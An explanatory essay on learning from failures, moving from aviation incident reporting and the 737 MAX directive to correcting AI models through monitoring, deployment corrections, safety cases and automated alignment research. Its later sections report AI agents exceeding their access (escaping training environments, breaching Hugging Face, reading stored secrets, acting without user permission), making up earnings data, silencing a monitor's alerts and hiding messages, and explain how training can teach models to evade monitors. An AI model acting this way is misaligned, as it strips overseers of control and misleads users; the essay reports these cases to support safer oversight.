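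A controller had cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without stating a minimum altitude. The captain believed the controller would not have cleared him unless he could safely descend straight to 1,800 feet, the altitude for the start of the final approach. His chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby segment of the route, but he decided this did not apply because he was not on that segment. The controller thought the pilots were responsible for staying clear of high ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), blamed the crew's decision to descend, but traced it to unclear procedures that led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. About half an hour before the crash, another crew had doubted a similar clearance, asked for the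 minimum altitude and landed safely.

### The warning that stayed at United

In October, about six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake. The pilots descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, missed the mountain, and realised what they had done only when they reviewed the approach after landing. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United.

The crew reported the event under a scheme that United had begun that January, which promised anonymity and no punishment. United staff contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) control tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flight on radar if they had time. They also went over the approach with several United pilots, who all read the chart correctly. United then reminded its crews to check every minimum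 altitude before descending, and decided that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA.

Asking a few pilots was a weak way to check how widespread the misreading was. If one pilot in ten would have misread the chart, there would still have been a 59% chance that five pilots chosen at random would all read it correctly (0.9⁵). A pilot who knows that a colleague has just misread a chart is also likely to study it more carefully than one who is busy flying.

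The FAA had also heard about the problem from the US Air Force, which questioned the procedure in 1967, and from TWA itself, which wrote in July 1970 that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA cautioned controllers about the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice less than six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had known of no such misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this and listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. United's warning might have saved flight 514 if it had reached TWA's pilots, because the captain would have had a reason to question the clearance. The FAA already had enough warnings, but it needed someone responsible for finishing the work it had started in 1970.

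### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but pilots would have to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the FAA helps to pay for it.

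*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People file few reports in a voluntary system if they expect to be fined.

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else can report an event or a hazard to the ASRS. The AI companies' agreement in the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is between companies. A report goes through these stages:

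1. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the person who sent it.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
4. NASA destroys the original and puts the most useful reports, without identities, in a public database.

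The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. Destroying the originals protects reporters, but it also means nobody can ask them new questions later.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the legal protection. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reporters' identities and not to use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

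- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake therefore has a good reason to report it quickly. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still on them.

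When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, with identities removed, to an organisation that can correct it. Urgent hazards go out as alert bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices, and NASA discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023, one notice concerned two charts, one of them for controllers, that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. A similar mismatch between pilots and controllers had contributed to the deaths on flight 514. The FAA replied that it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October, but NASA cannot order anyone to correct a chart or even to reply.

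### What 2.3 million reports can show

By April 2026 the ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA says the reports contributed to several lasting changes, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. It also concedes that no one can know how many accidents were prevented.

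Reports are better for learning that a hazard exists than for measuring how common it is or whether a correction has reduced it. The ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, but this growth could come from more flights, easier forms or greater trust. The annual total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is not evidence that crews had become more careful.

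Health care copied the idea, but the evidence that reports led to change is weaker. By the end of the 2010s England's national system was collecting about two million reports a year, roughly twenty times as many as NASA received in 2023, so few of them could be read by two specialists. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. The inspector general also found that hospitals rarely changed their practices in response to the reports they did receive. Collecting reports from a wider range of people can help capture more events. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers found others. However, more reports won't change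 hospital practices unless somebody has the time and authority to act on them.

### Investigators who advise and a regulator that orders

In American aviation that authority belongs to the FAA, while the NTSB investigates accidents. In 1975 Congress cut the NTSB's remaining ties to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The separation matters because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes of an accident, as they were in the crash of flight 514. The NTSB sent the FAA 14 recommendations after that crash. The FAA must answer such recommendations in writing, normally within 90 days, but it can decline to follow them.

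After flight 514, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are getting dangerously close to the ground, and it began adding an altitude warning to controllers' radar. Both can help no matter what the pilots and controllers have misunderstood. The TWA crew had only a simpler alarm, which first sounded seven seconds before impact.

The FAA's strongest tool for correcting an aircraft fault, short of grounding, is the airworthiness directive, a binding order that describes the unsafe condition, names the affected models, and states what owners must do and by when. After the compliance date, nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not meet it. A directive therefore extends a correction to every American aircraft of the type, and foreign regulators usually adopt it. It can also impose an inadequate correction just as widely, as the FAA's first directive on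 the Boeing 737 MAX did in November 2018.

### Two flights with the same sensor

The MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had the FAA's approval to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most crews did not know it existed.

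On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and completed the flight. Indonesia's investigators found that the captain recorded some of the warnings in the aircraft's log, but did not mention that the control column had shaken throughout the flight to warn of a stall, or that the crew had switched off the motor. Mechanics in Jakarta therefore lacked the most important information when they dealt with the logged faults and returned the aircraft to service.

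The same aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing employee asked in June 2016, two years before the Lion Air crash, what would happen if the sensor was faulty. An engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing had also known since August 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the crash.

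### The emergency directive

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. Airlines had three days to add a warning to the flight manual. The warning listed nine possible signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail moves when it should not. That procedure included the cut-off switches that pilots had used to save the flight from Bali.

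Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft but removed the reference. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser was more important than diagnosing MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the House committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that the list was too long and unspecific to help pilots tell what was wrong. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

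Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. On 27 November its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks.

### The estimate of 15 crashes

In early December the FAA's analysts estimated that if MCAS stayed as it was, the MAX fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December. The FAA expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

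The figure of 15 covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. The FAA did not intend to leave the software unchanged for that long, so the figure was not a prediction that it ignored. The decision to keep flying depended on the risk before July. That risk was much smaller if the analysts were right in their main assumption, that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when the fault occurred.

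The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the expected fault rate. If 1 in 100 crews fails to handle the fault, fifteen crashes imply about 1,500 occurrences. Spread over 4,800 aircraft each flying for 30 years, that is one occurrence every 96 years per aircraft. A fleet of about 400 aircraft would then have 2.4 occurrences in the seven months from December to July. The analysis therefore implied that another crew would probably face the fault before the correction was ready. The table shows how the risk changes with the share of crews who fail, if the fault occurs at random and everything else stays the same.

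| Share of crews who fail | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 4 | 375 | 46% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 70% |

Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years instead of 30. With that figure, the chances in the last column would range from 1.6% to 56%.

The FAA already had some evidence about the first column. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 would fail, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts was 2%. The crew that survived also had a third pilot to help. Neither crew had read the directive, so later crews might have done better. Other crews might also have recovered from the fault without reporting it. These possibilities were good reasons to find out how much the directive helped, but they didn't justify assuming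 that it had reduced failures to 1 in 100.

There was other evidence that the analysts' figure was too optimistic. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the simulator result with the FAA or the airlines.

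It is also unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. In February 2019 he and other officials had described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the committee who had known of the analysis at the time. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but the estimate comes from an FAA document.

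Meanwhile the number of aircraft at risk kept growing. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387.

### Ethiopian 302 and the test that nobody ran

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. Ethiopia's investigators found that the pilots used the cut-off switches, as the directive instructed, but then could not move the tail by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators argued that the crew had also managed the aircraft's thrust and trim poorly. Both accounts count against the 1-in-100 assumption, which required ordinary crews to recognise the fault and complete the whole recovery while several alarms were going off.

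The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after many other regulators had done so, and kept it out of service until November 2020. A new airworthiness directive required software that compares both sensors and activates only once for each event. The FAA also required pilots to practise handling the fault in a simulator.

Boeing and the FAA had defended the original arrangement by arguing that, as Bahrami put it, "Pilots are part of the system". The principle is sound, and every airliner relies on its pilots to handle engine failures, for example. But airlines train pilots for these and regularly test them in simulators, whereas in November 2018 they only had to add pages to a manual.

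A useful test of the directive would have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them only the new manual pages, and triggered the fault without warning, along with all its alarms. The test would have had to continue until the crews regained control, because finding the right switches was only part of the task. If one crew in four would have failed, a trial with ten crews would have had a 94% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Showing with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was no higher than the assumed 1 in 100 would have required about 300 crews without a single failure. The FAA could therefore have discovered with a small trial that the directive was inadequate, but it could not have shown that the directive was good enough before the software was due.

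## Why the loop is harder to close for AI models, and designs proposed for it

The FAA could eventually correct the 737 MAX because engineers could read its software, see that MCAS relied on one sensor, and install the same change on every aircraft. A trained AI model is harder to correct because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and there may be no single faulty part to find and replace.

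### Why a fix may not hold

Changes to a model's training may cause a problem only in combination, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025. Ezell and colleagues note that the suspected changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model, and ten changes take 1,024. The physicist who diagnosed the Therac-25 could reproduce its fault by typing faster, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model and then sample its answers many times, because the same prompt does not always produce the same reply.

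When engineers close one route, an AI agent may look for another, unlike water leaking from a reactor, because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks and closing the route doesn't change that. One OpenAI model searched public code for exposed login keys and tried disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the information, it made up earnings data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Models that work for longer also get more attempts, a danger that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting around a limit, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

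Training a model to give up sooner would reduce this risk but make the model less useful. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model showed less "laziness" when tasks became difficult, but sometimes went ahead without the user's permission.

Bad behavior can also carry over from one model to the next, because developers often build new models by training existing ones further. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion may have picked up its cheating from earlier training, which is a reason to check every model built on that training. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further training. The resulting models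 can start without Astra's faults if those came from the last round of training, but the faults may reappear if they came from the base model.

Agents also act faster than people respond. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets in five and a half hours, or nearly three a minute. At that rate, a half-hour delay would expose almost 90 secrets. In November, OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, in which time agents would read about two secrets at the July rate. The Control Room works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. But someone still has to give the order, and on 20 September the run continued for hours after a person began reviewing the alert.

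The July intrusion left more time to respond. When OpenAI replayed it with the new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A faster group of agents could leave people little time to act after reading the alert.

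Finally, training can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model can avoid the penalty by obeying the rule or by breaking it in ways that the monitor misses. A fall in alerts could therefore mean that the model breaks the rule less often or that the monitor catches it less often. For example, if a monitor catches 80 of 100 violations before the training and raises 20 alerts afterwards, violations may have fallen to 25 with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or stayed at 100 with the monitor catching only 20%.

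One precaution is to keep some detectors out of training, so that training does not reward the model for evading them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, the automated graders that reward a model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. This may keep the reasoning useful to monitors. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also tests, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

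### Corrections after release

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out an early plan for responding to such failures. They proposed that developers prepare several ways to restrict a released model, so that staff would have intermediate options between doing nothing and shutting it down. The table applies their five types of correction to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

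| Type of correction | What xAI could have done on 8 July |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block accounts that were provoking hateful replies |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of posts per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter replies, or let Grok read less of each thread |
| Restrict uses | Stop replies to questions about politics or religion |
| Shut down | Switch the bot off, as xAI eventually did |

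Partial restrictions disrupt a service less than a shutdown does, so staff may be able to order them sooner. For example, limiting how much of each thread Grok read might have made it less likely to answer hateful threads with hateful replies.

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four stages from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Preparation includes deciding what will trigger a restriction, who may order it, and what customers will use instead. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, which makes a popular type of agent practical for the first time. Journalists discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after adding other restrictions.

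This approach requires the company to control access to the model, so it does not work for models that anyone can download. It also assumes that the danger appears after release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, where there were no customers to restrict. All five corrections only contain the danger. Finding and removing the cause is left to the follow-up stage, when the pressure to restore service is strongest. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model may lose ground to less careful competitors, and they recommend a common approach across the industry.

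### From analysis to a list of fixes

Following up on an incident requires evidence about its cause. Ezell and colleagues match each possible cause of an agent incident to the information that could test it, such as activity logs, documents about the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Their scheme also helps identify who can act. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the developer can improve the filtering of inputs, and the company using the agent can block sites known to carry such text. The scheme is good for generating explanations, but confirming an explanation that involves the model's training may still require expensive experiments.

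Lessons must also reach other companies. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied had reporting systems beyond independent incident databases. AI still relies heavily on such databases, which often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Wei and Heim suggest several reporting channels, each for a group of people likely to know about different incidents. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI equivalent could have one channel for developers' staff and another for contractors such as Irregular, which learned in July 2026 that a fault in its tests affected several clients.

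Sidhu and colleagues report that no widely adopted system collects near misses in AI. They also found that the European Commission's reporting form asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it. This could be when the harm stopped or when somebody fixed the system. For Grok's first incident, in February 2025, those dates were at least eleven weeks apart. A register that records only the earlier date cannot show how many fixes are unfinished.

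### Too many alerts and too many open fixes

Better detection creates more work for the people who must respond. Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious violation. Its monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. Staff then receive 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them real. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes 168 hours a day. Staff may start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly, which Sidhu and colleagues call alert fatigue.

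A second automated check can help, and OpenAI's monitoring works in such layers. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, staff can review the remaining alerts, about 58 with eight of them real, in ten hours. However, one more violation a day will be missed. More will be missed if the same trick gets past both checks, as could have happened with Anthropic's older monitor, which the model's own reasoning misled.

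Confirmed problems then wait for someone to fix them. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, a team that can complete ten fixes a month and receives eight has four open on average, each taking about two weeks from arrival to completion. With nine arrivals a month, nine are open and each takes a month. At 9.5, 19 are open and each takes two months. Managers may regard a team working near capacity as efficient, but it leaves weaknesses open for much longer than one with more slack. If more than ten problems arrive a month, the backlog keeps growing.

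A backlog of open cases is less dangerous if the affected work stops in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a "significant number" of OpenAI's workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training tasks in April had a similar effect. These pauses are expensive, so they create pressure to close cases early, as Morton Thiokol tried to do with the O-rings.

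### Letting agents search for the fix

AI agents could do some of the repairs themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models, with minimal human help, to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this approach on ten types of failure, including deception, invented facts, and obedience to instructions hidden in data. That study was part of a research programme run by Anthropic.

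For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to retrain a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the retrained model on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's scores and code before they tried again.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, training that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to perfect honesty. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so that an agent could not make up for failure on one test with success on the others. Scores of 80%, 80% and zero give an overall score of zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 53%. The evaluator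 also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and a monitor checked each method's code for shortcuts such as training on the test data.

The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

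That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but they could not see its score and revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about two percentage points, the best would look around five points better than it was, which is only a small part of the 65-point gap. The researchers' inability to revise may explain more. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

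They also found, more importantly for incident response, that the improvement did not generalise when agents worked on only one test. A company that retrains a model until it passes a replay of one incident could have the same problem, so several different tests of the same weakness would be safer.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. No such test existed for agents leaving messages in folder names, and someone had to notice that behaviour before anyone could write one. OpenAI wrote new tests after noticing failures in its long-running model, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. Automation can therefore speed up the search for a corrective action and part of the effectiveness check, but people or monitors must first recognise a new kind of failure.

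### Safety cases before training continues

Someone must also decide whether the repaired model is safe enough for work to resume. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend basing such decisions on safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power already use.

On 28 September 2026, while its own training was paused, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under its guidelines, developers would store agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter, and a serious alert would page a person and pause the run automatically. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

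A safety case makes a restart condition easier to examine because it breaks the decision into claims. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of escaping during a run, the monitor misses 10% of escapes, and staff stop half of the detected ones too late. The chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is 2.75% (5% × (10% + 90% × 50%)). Halving the share of escapes the monitor misses reduces this only to 2.6%, while cutting late stops from 50% to 5% reduces it to 0.7%. Neither of the two assumptions OpenAI described in its safety case for the September training run concerned how quickly staff would stop an escape.

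A safety case is harder to make for training than for a finished product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. During training the system itself changes, and by the end it may be able to defeat a barrier that would have stopped it at the start. A safety case for training therefore needs to state how capable the model can become before the argument no longer holds. OpenAI gives a similar reason for doubting that its safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation.

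People can also be confident in a structured argument that is wrong, as AECL was in its safety analysis of the Therac-25. The best protection is a reviewer who gains nothing from approval, but OpenAI's process is largely internal. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Its internal safety group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. Thezvi was unsure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

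### Can organisations learn to run hazardous systems safely?

All these designs assume that an organisation can learn from failure quickly enough. Social scientists have disagreed about this since the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies that had few serious accidents despite doing dangerous work, and called them high-reliability organisations. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, and staff trained constantly and checked one another's work. Authority could also move to whoever saw the danger, so a junior sailor on a carrier could stop a landing.

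Charles Perrow, who developed the idea of tight coupling, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some systems small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody can foresee. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can fail or affect other parts. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. In January 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland. Its mission was to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell an attack from a technical fault. If the bomber had hit the radar, the accident might have looked like an attack. Sagan also found that organisations played down failures to protect their reputations and interests, which kept them from learning.

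AI companies have adopted some habits of high-reliability organisations. OpenAI detected an escape in September much faster than it had detected one in July. Any employee can now propose an incident for disclosure, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days. An incident qualifies for disclosure even if it caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

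But carrier crews practise on equipment that changes slowly. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so staff had little time to learn how one model fails before the next was nearly ready. OpenAI wrote on 16 September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

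Several events of 2026 fit Perrow's argument better. In two of them, a safeguard became part of the failure. OpenAI's agents got online through the package server it had provided in place of direct internet access, and in October a faulty monitor held up an agent's work until the agent silenced the monitor's alerts. Sagan's point about politics also applies, since Irregular argued that breaches affecting several clients were not really separate incidents.

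Neither theory is easy to disprove. Perrow's followers can say that a safe system has not had its accident yet, and their opponents can say that an organisation that had one was no longer highly reliable. The theories are more useful as guides to what to change. Perrow's favours simplifying systems over adding monitors, and OpenAI has partly done so by removing shared services and barring internet access from frontier training. Wei and Heim use his theory to argue for incident reporting, since tests before release will not be enough if serious accidents are inevitable.

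Whether feedback is enough depends partly on the kind of problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems that lack a scientific answer from those where companies have failed to apply an accepted one. Slow shutdowns and neglected alerts are mostly failures to apply known answers, and the Berkeley group's findings suggest that a disciplined organisation can reduce them. Hidden behaviour and failures whose causes lie inside a trained model still need scientific answers. An organisation cannot learn from a failure it cannot see, or from a first accident that leaves nobody able to make the correction. Protection against such failures and accidents has to come from limits set in advance on what a model can access, or from a decision not to run it.
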